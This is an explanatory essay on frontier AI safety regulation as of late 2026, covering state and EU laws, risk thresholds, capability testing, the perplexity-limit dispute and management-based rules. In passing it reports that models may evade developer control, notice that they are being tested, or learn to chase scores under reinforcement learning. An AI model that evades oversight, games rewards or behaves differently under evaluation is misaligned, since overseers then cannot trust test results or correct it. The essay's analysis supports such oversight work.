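# Who should decide what counts as adequate safety for frontier AI: developers, regulators or courts

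## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions in advanced science and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Since 2024 the European Union and several US states have placed legal duties on these companies, because a model with these abilities could help someone cause harm on a very large scale, or could cause such harm itself if its developer lost control of it. These laws require developers to manage such risks, but they rarely specify how safe is safe enough or who decides.

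Most lawmakers chose computing power to define which companies their rules cover. California defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros, counting every calculation in training). Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year have heavier duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, puts the European Union's threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. This difference affects who has to comply. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates from May 2026 of three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen more between the two thresholds.

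The harms at issue are rare and very large. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of California's statute, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition. The European list is wider and, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

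A duty to manage these risks still leaves open most of what the developer must do. CSIS found the same core in every scheme it compared: the developer writes a safety framework (a document on how it assesses severe risks and when it applies safeguards), publishes it, assesses the risks and reduces them. California's statute lists ten subjects, such as thresholds, mitigations and the security of the model itself, and requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. The list sets no minimum for any of them. A California Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch". CSIS describes the EU AI Act's four duties for the most advanced models as broadly worded, without specific compliance measures.

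People on both sides of the argument are troubled by vague wording. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Companies cannot plan around a duty they cannot interpret, and the public gains little if any plan would satisfy it.

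### The parts of a safety requirement

In an invented case, a developer has finished training a model and plans to release it next month. In the developer's own tests, the model finds previously unknown flaws in widely used software and writes working code to exploit them. This ability could help a hospital's security team repair its systems or help a criminal gang shut the hospital down. The developer has trained the model to refuse requests that look malicious, put a filter in front of it, and assigned staff to watch for suspicious accounts. The law's only sentence on the matter requires a developer to have "adequate safeguards" against catastrophic harm before release.

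Something similar happened in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems. CSIS recounts that the White House then briefly explored government review of such models before release.

The sentence in the law doesn't settle whether the developer in the invented case can go ahead, because it barely specifies the five parts of a safety requirement. A safety requirement is a duty concerning the safety of a developer's models or the way it manages their risks. Someone has to decide each part: the harm covered, the measure, the threshold, the evidence needed and the action that follows.

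Which harms a law covers can by itself determine whether a developer owes a duty. Suppose the gang chooses the hospital and directs every step of the attack, using the model as an assistant. California's definition covers expert help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when a model conducts them without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, the gang's attack falls outside that definition regardless of how many patients die. Kodama and Chen's summary lists "autonomous cyberattacks" in the Californian column and "cyber offense" in the European one. The same developer may therefore owe a duty for the same model in Europe but not in California.

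The measure is what the developer must do about the harm. It might train the model to refuse, check customers' identities, sell only to vetted security teams, or guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who steals them run a copy. A rule can require a specific step or only set a goal. On theft, the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how companies can meet the AI Act, sets a goal. Kodama and Chen explain that a signatory must plan to protect against at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, and must then adopt "appropriate" security. Someone other than the developer has set the minimum and the developer chooses how to meet it, but someone must still decide the narrower question of whether the chosen security is "appropriate".

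A threshold marks the point at which a safeguard or restriction applies, and the word can refer to capability or to risk. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to break into a well-defended network unaided. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability or severity of harm that will be accepted, such as a one-in-ten-thousand chance per year of an attack costing $1 billion. Testers can check a model's ability more or less directly, but the probability of harm also depends on how many attackers there are and how hard they try. The 10^26 figure is neither kind of threshold and determines only whom the law covers. California lets the company set capability thresholds, and its statute refers to the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer".

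Evidence is whatever is required to show that the measure works, including who runs the tests, for how long and on which version of the model. The European document goes further on this than the Californian one. The Code recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days with a model before release and, with some exceptions, calls for independent outside evaluators as well as the company's own. It also allows for access to a version with most of its guardrails removed. California requires a summary of the developer's assessments and of how far outsiders took part. The choice could be decisive for the cyber model, since a tester given three days with the public version may see only refusals, whereas a month with the unguarded version would show what someone who stole the weights would get.

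If a requirement doesn't say what a developer must do when the evidence is bad, the developer could test the cyber model thoroughly, publish alarming results and release it anyway. California's statute requires the developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its mitigations "as part of the decision to deploy", but leaves that decision to the developer. Help Net Security reports that the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand corrective steps and impose fines. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

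### Who can fill them in, and when

Six kinds of actor can supply the detail that a safety requirement leaves out, and they do so at different times. Ex ante specification means deciding what a requirement demands before the developer deploys the model. Ex post determination means deciding after an event, usually in court, what the developer should have done. The table shows how each actor might define "adequate safeguards" for the cyber model. The entries are illustrative and are not taken from any actual law.

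| Who decides | When | What "adequate safeguards" might mean for the cyber model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Before deployment | The company's published framework promises a filter that stops nine in ten malicious test requests |
| Legislature | Before deployment | A statute forbids anonymous accounts for any model that can write working attack code |
| Agency | Before deployment, with later revisions | A regulation prescribes the tests and the pass mark, and officials raise the mark as models improve |
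| Standards body | Before deployment | A technical standard describes how to test and monitor, and the law refers to it |
| Private verifier | Before deployment, or at intervals | An accredited firm examines the safeguards and gives or withholds its approval |
| Court | After harm | A judge or jury decides whether a careful developer would also have checked customers' identities |

A penalty comes after the conduct it punishes, but the rule may be set earlier. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the developer wrote the duty it is punished for breaking before the breach occurred. In a negligence suit, an injured person claims that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and the court decides what care required when it already knows about the accident.

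Some decisions fall between the two moments. A company that declines to sign the EU Code, as Meta did, must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means", a phrase Kodama and Chen quote from the AI Act. The Commission may be assessing those means after the model has gone on sale but before anyone has been harmed.

Different actors can fill in the five parts. In the cyber case, a legislature could define the harm, the developer could choose the safeguards, an agency could set the capability threshold, a private firm could run the tests, and a court could still award damages to the hospital. Most of the argument over frontier AI law is about how to divide these jobs, even when the participants talk as if they were choosing a single decision-maker.

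### Compliance and adequacy

Compliance means that the developer did what the applicable document requires. Safety measures are adequate if they reduce the risk to an acceptable level, so a developer can comply fully with a weak plan and still have inadequate measures.

Suppose the framework for the cyber model promises a filter that blocks at least 90 percent of malicious test requests. The developer measures it honestly and finds that it blocks 95 percent, so it has complied with the framework. But an attacker can reword a blocked request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent, so the filter barely slows a persistent attacker. Conversely, a developer that promised to hire three outside testers and hired only two has broken its framework, even if its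 safeguards would stop any attacker.

Much of the enforcement in current law concerns compliance. The California provision that Kodama and Chen quote penalizes missing or defective documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework, but it does not penalize having a weak framework. Even compliance may be hard to establish. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

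Illinois has tried to close that gap. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The bill text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, describe material departures from it and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework's thresholds are sensible or the safeguards strong enough. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That objection would be stronger against an audit of adequacy,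 but it has some force here because an auditor who finds a promise to "monitor accounts appropriately" must still decide whether the developer kept it.

### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act, in the amended form that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. At first it mainly requires large developers to file disclosure statements, and the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Similar bills were pending in Michigan and Massachusetts when CSIS closed its survey in June, and a Utah legislator plans to reintroduce one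 in the coming session. In the European Union, the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information that month (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI safety. A June 2026 executive order only set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) noted on 2 December that comprehensive federal legislation was still absent. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that covers risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, has not passed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that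 Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is reworking it to override only state laws that are less strict.

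## Why adequate safety is hard to define

No developer can reduce the risk from a highly capable model to zero, so calling its safety "adequate" means accepting some risk. Yet when the White House was considering government review of new models in 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, wanted companies to release them after "they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that nobody can bring the risks "to precisely zero" but that good choices can make them very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and replies that even Anthropic's practices, which Amodei holds up as an example to the industry, are "woefully inadequate". Such disagreements can be about how likely harm is or about how much risk anyone should accept.

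Setting what risk managers call a "risk acceptance criterion" means deciding both how much risk is acceptable and on what basis, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The EU AI Act's criterion for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, is that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" (quoted in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). That phrase does not specify who judges the risk or by what test.

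In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage calls for "standards", meaning a detailed, mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough" for the most capable systems. It would be precise where companies need predictability and looser elsewhere, and experts would keep revising it. Governments, insurers and customers could then give companies reasons to meet the standard, and outsiders could look for evidence that they had. Brundage compares such standards to limits on contaminants in food and the tests an airplane must pass. But regulators have no agreed unit for measuring the danger of an AI model, as food laboratories do for contaminants.

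### Five criteria, one model

The developer of the cyber model from the hospital example wants to sell it to the public with refusal training, a filter and account monitoring. The figures that follow are invented. Suppose that twenty criminal groups a year try to use the model for a major attack, that each has a 5 percent chance of getting useful help past the safeguards, and that such help leads to a billion-dollar attack one time in 2,000. The chance of a billion-dollar attack each year is then 20 × 0.05 × 1/2,000 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, and the expected damage is $500,000 a year.

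Under a **fixed risk threshold** of 1 in 10,000 per year, the model fails by a factor of five. Britain's nuclear industry uses limits of this sort. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a risk of death is unacceptable there above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. To apply such a limit to AI, somebody with authority has to set the number, and the developer has to estimate the probability of harm. Engineering alone can't determine the right number, because it depends on what people gain from the technology, who bears the danger and how much worse they consider one large disaster than many small accidents. A limit on each model also doesn't limit the total risk, since ten models that each just meet it could together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year.

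British safety law also requires companies to reduce risk **as far as reasonably practicable**. On the usual reading, a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the harm it would prevent. Suppose identity checks would cost the developer $5 million a year in staff and lost sales, and would halve the chance of a billion-dollar attack. They would prevent $250,000 of expected damage, a twentieth of their cost. If the regulator sets the limit at ten to one, the developer can leave out the checks and the model passes. This criterion requires an estimate of the cost and effect of every precaution the developer has not taken. The developer knows most about those costs and has a reason to overstate them. The regulator makes a value judgment when it sets the ratio and when it puts a price on injuries and deaths.

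**Weighing benefits against costs** means comparing the release with the next best option, which for the cyber model might be selling only to vetted security teams. Suppose a public release would let small hospitals and businesses repair their systems sooner, saving them $3 million a year. That is six times the expected damage, so the model passes. Someone must estimate both the benefits and the harms, and decide whether savings for the model's customers can make up for injuries to patients who never used it. This test gives safety less weight than the ten-to-one rule does, because it would never justify spending $5 million to prevent $2.5 million of damage. Courts apply a version of it in negligence cases.

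Developers increasingly argue from **marginal risk**, the difference a model makes relative to some baseline. If a rival already sells a model whose risk the same method puts at 1 in 1,000 per year, the new one is acceptable under this argument because attackers gain little from it. Keeping a model off the market does prevent little harm when an equivalent is on sale, and a comparison is less sensitive to errors that affect both estimates equally. But the result depends on the baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use different ones, including human performance. The same model might fail if it were compared with what a gang could do without AI. And if each new model attracts its own attackers, ten models at 1 in 2,000, each safer than the rival's, add up to a risk of about 1 in 200.

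**Parity with best industry practice** doesn't require a probability. The developer in the example doesn't check customers' identities before offering advanced cyber tools, so it fails if the two leading companies do. An auditor can establish that by comparing practices, but someone still has to decide whose practice is best and whether it is good enough. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. In an industry like that, a company could match most of its competitors while doing very little.

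The table shows the verdicts for the original estimate and for estimates ten times lower and ten times higher. The rival's risk stays at 1 in 1,000 in all three cases.

| Criterion | 1 in 20,000 per year | 1 in 2,000 per year | 1 in 200 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| As far as reasonably practicable, at ten to one | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Benefits against costs | Pass | Pass | Fail |
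| No riskier than the rival's model | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Parity with best practice | Fail | Fail | Fail |

At 1 in 200, the expected damage rises to $5 million and exceeds the $3 million benefit. Identity checks costing $5 million would now prevent $2.5 million of expected damage. That two-to-one ratio is well within the ten-to-one rule, so the developer has to add the checks.

A tenfold error is easy to make. The 5 percent figure assumes that each group tries once. If each group tries twenty times, the figure becomes the 64 percent worked out earlier, and the yearly risk rises to about 1 in 156, nearly thirteen times the original estimate. If each group tries once but there are only two groups instead of twenty, the risk falls to 1 in 20,000. Neither the developer nor a regulator has good data on how many groups will try or how often. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*,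 which Governor Newsom commissioned, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write that experts disagree on the probability of severe harm from AI. A legislature could therefore set a limit of 1 in 10,000 and still leave whoever estimates the risk to decide whether a developer has met it.

### Which harms count

Legislatures have so far specified the size of a catastrophe much more exactly than its probability. According to CSIS, the US bills began with a threshold of 100 deaths. California lowered it to 50 in the final text of SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed, as did the Massachusetts bill. The vetoed SB 1047 would have set the damage threshold at $500 million, half the $1 billion in the current laws.

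These figures apply to a single incident, which produces odd results. If criminals used the cyber model in 500 separate attacks costing $5 million each, the damage would total $2.5 billion without any one attack reaching the threshold. An attack that killed 40 patients and cost $900 million would fall below both the death and damage thresholds.

The European approach is broader. According to CSIS, a "serious incident" under the EU rules can be the death of, or serious harm to, a single person. It can also be a serious breach of cybersecurity, a grave and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or grave damage to property or the environment. This definition determines what a company must report after the event, and is separate from the list of systemic risks the company must manage beforehand.

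A wider list of harms protects people from more of them, but it makes the acceptable level of risk harder to state. A regulator could limit the chance of an attack that kills 50 people to 1 in 10,000, but that limit makes little sense for violations of fundamental rights by a model with hundreds of millions of users, because some violation is close to certain. The regulator would need to specify how many violations are acceptable and how serious they can be, and there is no agreed way to count them.

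Neither approach specifies an acceptable probability. California's definition refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe, and "material" is the closest it comes to a number. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is material. Most of the schemes that CSIS compared require developers to sort risks into tiers and disclose what level of risk they consider acceptable. The legislature has therefore let developers decide how likely the disasters it listed may be.

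### Why developers test for capability instead

Developers mostly set capability thresholds instead of stating a probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats these thresholds as a form of risk acceptance criterion, because reaching one can trigger additional safeguards.

The main advantage of using capability to define safety is that a developer can test it before release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says it is extremely difficult to model every possible risk scenario, and recommends starting with a limited number. It also recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion. The estimate for the cyber model would not meet that standard, because it depends on guesses about the gangs. A capability test doesn't require those guesses, because the developer can build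 a copy of a hospital network and see whether the model breaks in.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons risk in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model adds. Developers set thresholds in their safety frameworks by naming in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk "in the absence of sufficient" safeguards. The developer therefore judges what is intolerable when it draws up the list, and someone must still decide which safeguards are sufficient, a question the thresholds were supposed to answer.

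Capability thresholds are also only as reliable as the tests behind them. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded work on AI safety, warns that capability evaluations are "not on track" for the role policymakers expect them to play. Bommasani and colleagues likewise point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. A model that fails a test may still have the capability, because the testers may have used the wrong instructions, given it poor tools or stopped too soon. A test can also become so easy that it no longer distinguishes strong models from one another. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions on which scores can't rise much above 93 percent because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors.

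Models may also notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company can't put a model in every possible situation and that a test that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. It also reports that models that often reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests can help compare models. But a safety threshold requires an accurate measure of how well a model behaves in absolute terms, which a test can get wrong even when it ranks models correctly.

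The strength of safeguards is no easier to establish. Suppose the cyber model's filter blocks all of 1,000 malicious test requests. By a standard statistical rule, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would need some 30,000 requests without a failure. Even that result would hold only for requests like those tested, and real attackers look for requests that nobody has tested.

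Experience with released models can't yet fill the gap. Ten models on sale for three years without a catastrophe provide thirty model-years of evidence, but by the same rule, it would take about 30,000 to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting adverse events after release, which could show how often safeguards fail in small ways and so improve the estimates for the first terms of the cyber calculation. The reports would be less useful for estimating how often a small failure leads to a billion-dollar one.

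A model can also become more capable after its developer has tested it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recounts in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that GPT-4 turned out to be good at working through problems step by step in writing. OpenAI then developed that ability deliberately, which led to today's reasoning models. Even accurate tests of GPT-4 at its release could have missed the abilities that the next round of training would bring out. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want policymakers to be able to change a threshold's metric as well as its value.

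### The dispute over perplexity

Companies' capability thresholds are hard to compare because each company writes its own list and runs its own tests. In the same essay, from November 2026, Pachocki proposed a common scale based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it did not see in training. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and a lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI measures this loss on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which on the usual natural-log scale means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent. A recent model scored 0.76, which corresponds to about 47 percent.

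Pachocki argues that tests for particular abilities can miss new ones. As the figure fell, abilities appeared that no one had predicted: fluent conversation at about 0.99, useful step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91, and major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. He expects more between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A general measure could warn of dangers no one has thought to test for. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

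OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and the limits could move as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards". At the first threshold, they would look mainly at whether people can still monitor the model. They consider perplexity, "used alongside other evaluations", the most promising basis for the thresholds. They say they want other companies to join because, when OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, it put itself at a real competitive disadvantage without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

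Developers could soon reach a limit of this kind. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from OpenAI's figures for 13 models that the company's log-perplexity fell about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, a developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

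Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, publishes Anthropic's own figures and offers to work on shared measures. But he argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of what makes current models capable comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards them for completing tasks.

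The evidence comes partly from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for loss against Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

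A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Patel (2026), writing from outside OpenAI and Anthropic, also notes that two models with nearly the same loss can behave very differently on a particular task.

Kaplan also argues that companies could game the measure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, he cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. A company facing a limit on loss could stop pretraining just short of it and put the rest of its effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers that dangerous in itself, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals its developer did not intend.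 He adds that Anthropic's larger recent models score better on automated tests for misaligned behavior, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. On those figures, pushing companies toward smaller pretrained models could worsen misalignment. Kaplan warns, however, that models are increasingly aware of being tested, which complicates the comparison.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that other critics, including Microsoft's AI chief, doubted that companies could compare their scores, because developers use different training data, test texts and ways of dividing text into tokens. It also reports that researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the data, observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar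 scores although almost three years separated them. A limit based on perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

These objections defeat a limit based on loss alone, but both OpenAI texts call for other measurements too. Pachocki's essay also lists the difficulty of comparing companies and the failure to capture advances outside pretraining among the measure's weaknesses. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much weight to give perplexity. Kaplan would rely on a capability index measured after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also have outside auditors work inside the companies. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants to track how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and whether monitoring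 is improving. Companies can train toward benchmarks too, so a capability index would need its own protection against gaming.

With a better measure, developers could tell more reliably when they had reached a limit, but they would still need to know where the limit is and what would entitle them to go past it. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. Altman and Brockman accept that applying any shared standard will take "some degree of judgment". They say society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they do not propose a body to make that decision.

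## Procedural and substantive requirements

A legislature can require developers to look for dangers and plan for them even if it can't say how safe is safe enough, and most current frontier AI laws take this approach. If it requires a particular safeguard or result instead, someone in government has to know which safeguard works or which result to require.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, studied this choice in the pipeline and offshore oil industries, where the worst accidents are rare and very large. The Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts rules in two ways. A rule can require a firm to do something (a "means") or to reach a result (an "end"). It can also address one step on the way to an accident ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). The industrial examples in the table are the Academies' own, and the AI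 examples are invented.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Install a particular type of valve. *AI:* let nobody copy a model's weights without a second employee's approval | Keep sulfur dioxide emissions below a set level. *AI:* give harmful answers to no more than 1 in 1,000 malicious test requests |
| Whole problem | Establish and carry out a safety management program. *AI:* run a system for finding and reducing catastrophic risks | Keep the workplace free from recognized hazards. *AI:* avoid contributing to a catastrophe |

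The duty to run a risk-management system is procedural, and the other three are substantive. Each requires something different of the regulator. An inspector can easily check whether a second employee approved each copy of the weights, but whoever writes that rule must know that the control works at every company it covers. A limit on the rate of harmful answers lets the developer choose the method, but it works only if someone can measure the rate reliably. A management duty suits problems whose results are hard to measure, but the regulator needs staff who can tell a good plan from a poor one.

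A general duty to avoid catastrophe targets the harm directly but tells developers almost nothing in advance about what to do. It works mainly through penalties and lawsuits afterwards. The Academies doubt that penalties and lawsuits are enough where the harm could be catastrophic, because firms may believe the accident won't happen to them or count on bankruptcy to limit what they pay. The vetoed California bill SB 1047 combined such a duty with a procedural one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the bill as requiring developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm.

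Duties to publish information are harder to classify, and the Academies do so by purpose. Publication is a required action on one step if the aim is to inform the public, but a simple kind of management rule if the aim is to make managers confront their own firm's part in the problem. If a developer publishes a safety framework that nobody inside the company uses, it has at most informed the public.

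### How a management-based rule works

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer distinguish three points at which a government can intervene: when a firm plans, when it acts and when it produces results. The procedural approach, which they call management-based regulation, applies at the planning stage.

Food safety is one of their main examples. For decades, US government inspectors checked meat by looking at and smelling carcasses, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996, the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to write and follow their own safety plans, under a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP).

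A plant that makes cooked sausages, for example, first draws a flow chart of its production and lists what could go wrong at each stage, such as bacteria surviving the cooker. It then picks the points where it can control each hazard and sets a limit at each point, perhaps a minimum temperature at the center of the sausage. It decides how often to measure the temperature and what to do when a batch falls short. It also keeps records, checks whether the plan is working and revises it. Government inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

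The developer of the cyber model from the hospital example could go through the same cycle. It would list the ways criminals might use the model and choose points of control, such as account opening and the request filter. It might require the filter to block 99 percent of a fresh set of malicious requests each week, and commit to suspending public access whenever the filter does worse. It would revise the plan after each incident. A regulator would read the logs and repeat some of the tests, but no one outside the company would have decided that 99 percent was the right figure.

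The US rule on hazardous chemicals requires firms to certify their operating procedures every year, arrange compliance audits every three years and update the procedures when a process changes. Regulators developed the rule after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people.

Supporters of management-based rules point out that a firm knows its own operations better than any official does. Managers may also be more willing to follow rules they wrote themselves. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management-based rules can work well where firms differ widely and regulators have trouble monitoring results.

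### The case against fixed rules for AI

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), argue for regulating AI through a flexible duty on companies to keep monitoring and controlling their systems (a leash) rather than through fixed rules that name the permitted designs or results (guardrails). One of their examples is a ban on using race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate from zip codes, which may correlate with race, and the ban could stop developers from finding and correcting the problem. A general-purpose model may also write software, summarize research and advise patients, and its developer may change it within months. Coglianese and Crum argue that no regulator can list in advance everything that might go wrong.

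They accept some fixed rules. A standard braking test is reasonable for a car whose brakes use AI, because the task is narrow. They would also accept a rule requiring chatbots to answer requests for self-harm instructions with crisis hotline information. They find both approaches in the EU AI Act, which bans some uses and prescribes statistical properties for certain training data, but also requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems.

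Variety among developers is a weaker argument against fixed rules for frontier AI than for AI as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten. These firms build broadly similar models, and thieves want the model weights from each of them. A rule requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights would suit them all, and new training methods wouldn't make it outdated. Technical change is a stronger argument against fixed rules, especially for tests of what a model can do, because later models can gain abilities that the tests don't cover. Fixed rules therefore look more promising for security than for judging dangerous abilities.

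Coglianese and Crum concede that their leash approach requires constant oversight, because firms may otherwise "go through the motions" when they write their plans. They therefore want regulators or outside auditors to examine the plans, with access to information about how the company trained the system and how the system operates.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't work out what she was. The human supervisor in the car, whose job was to take over, was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum, who discuss the case, suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. The case also illustrates that a safeguard in a plan, such as a human supervisor, does little good if nobody checks that it works.

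### What happened in other industries

In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that required factories to review their production and plan how to reduce the risk from toxic chemicals, but didn't require any particular reduction. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some subject to the laws and some not. The regulated plants had larger decreases in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Because the comparison included plants outside those laws, a nationwide decline can't explain the difference, so planning duties can evidently change what firms do.

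The plants in that comparison reported their own releases, which complicates the result. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* explains that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports. AI incident reports will have the same problem, since their number could rise because there are more accidents or because companies are reporting them more honestly.

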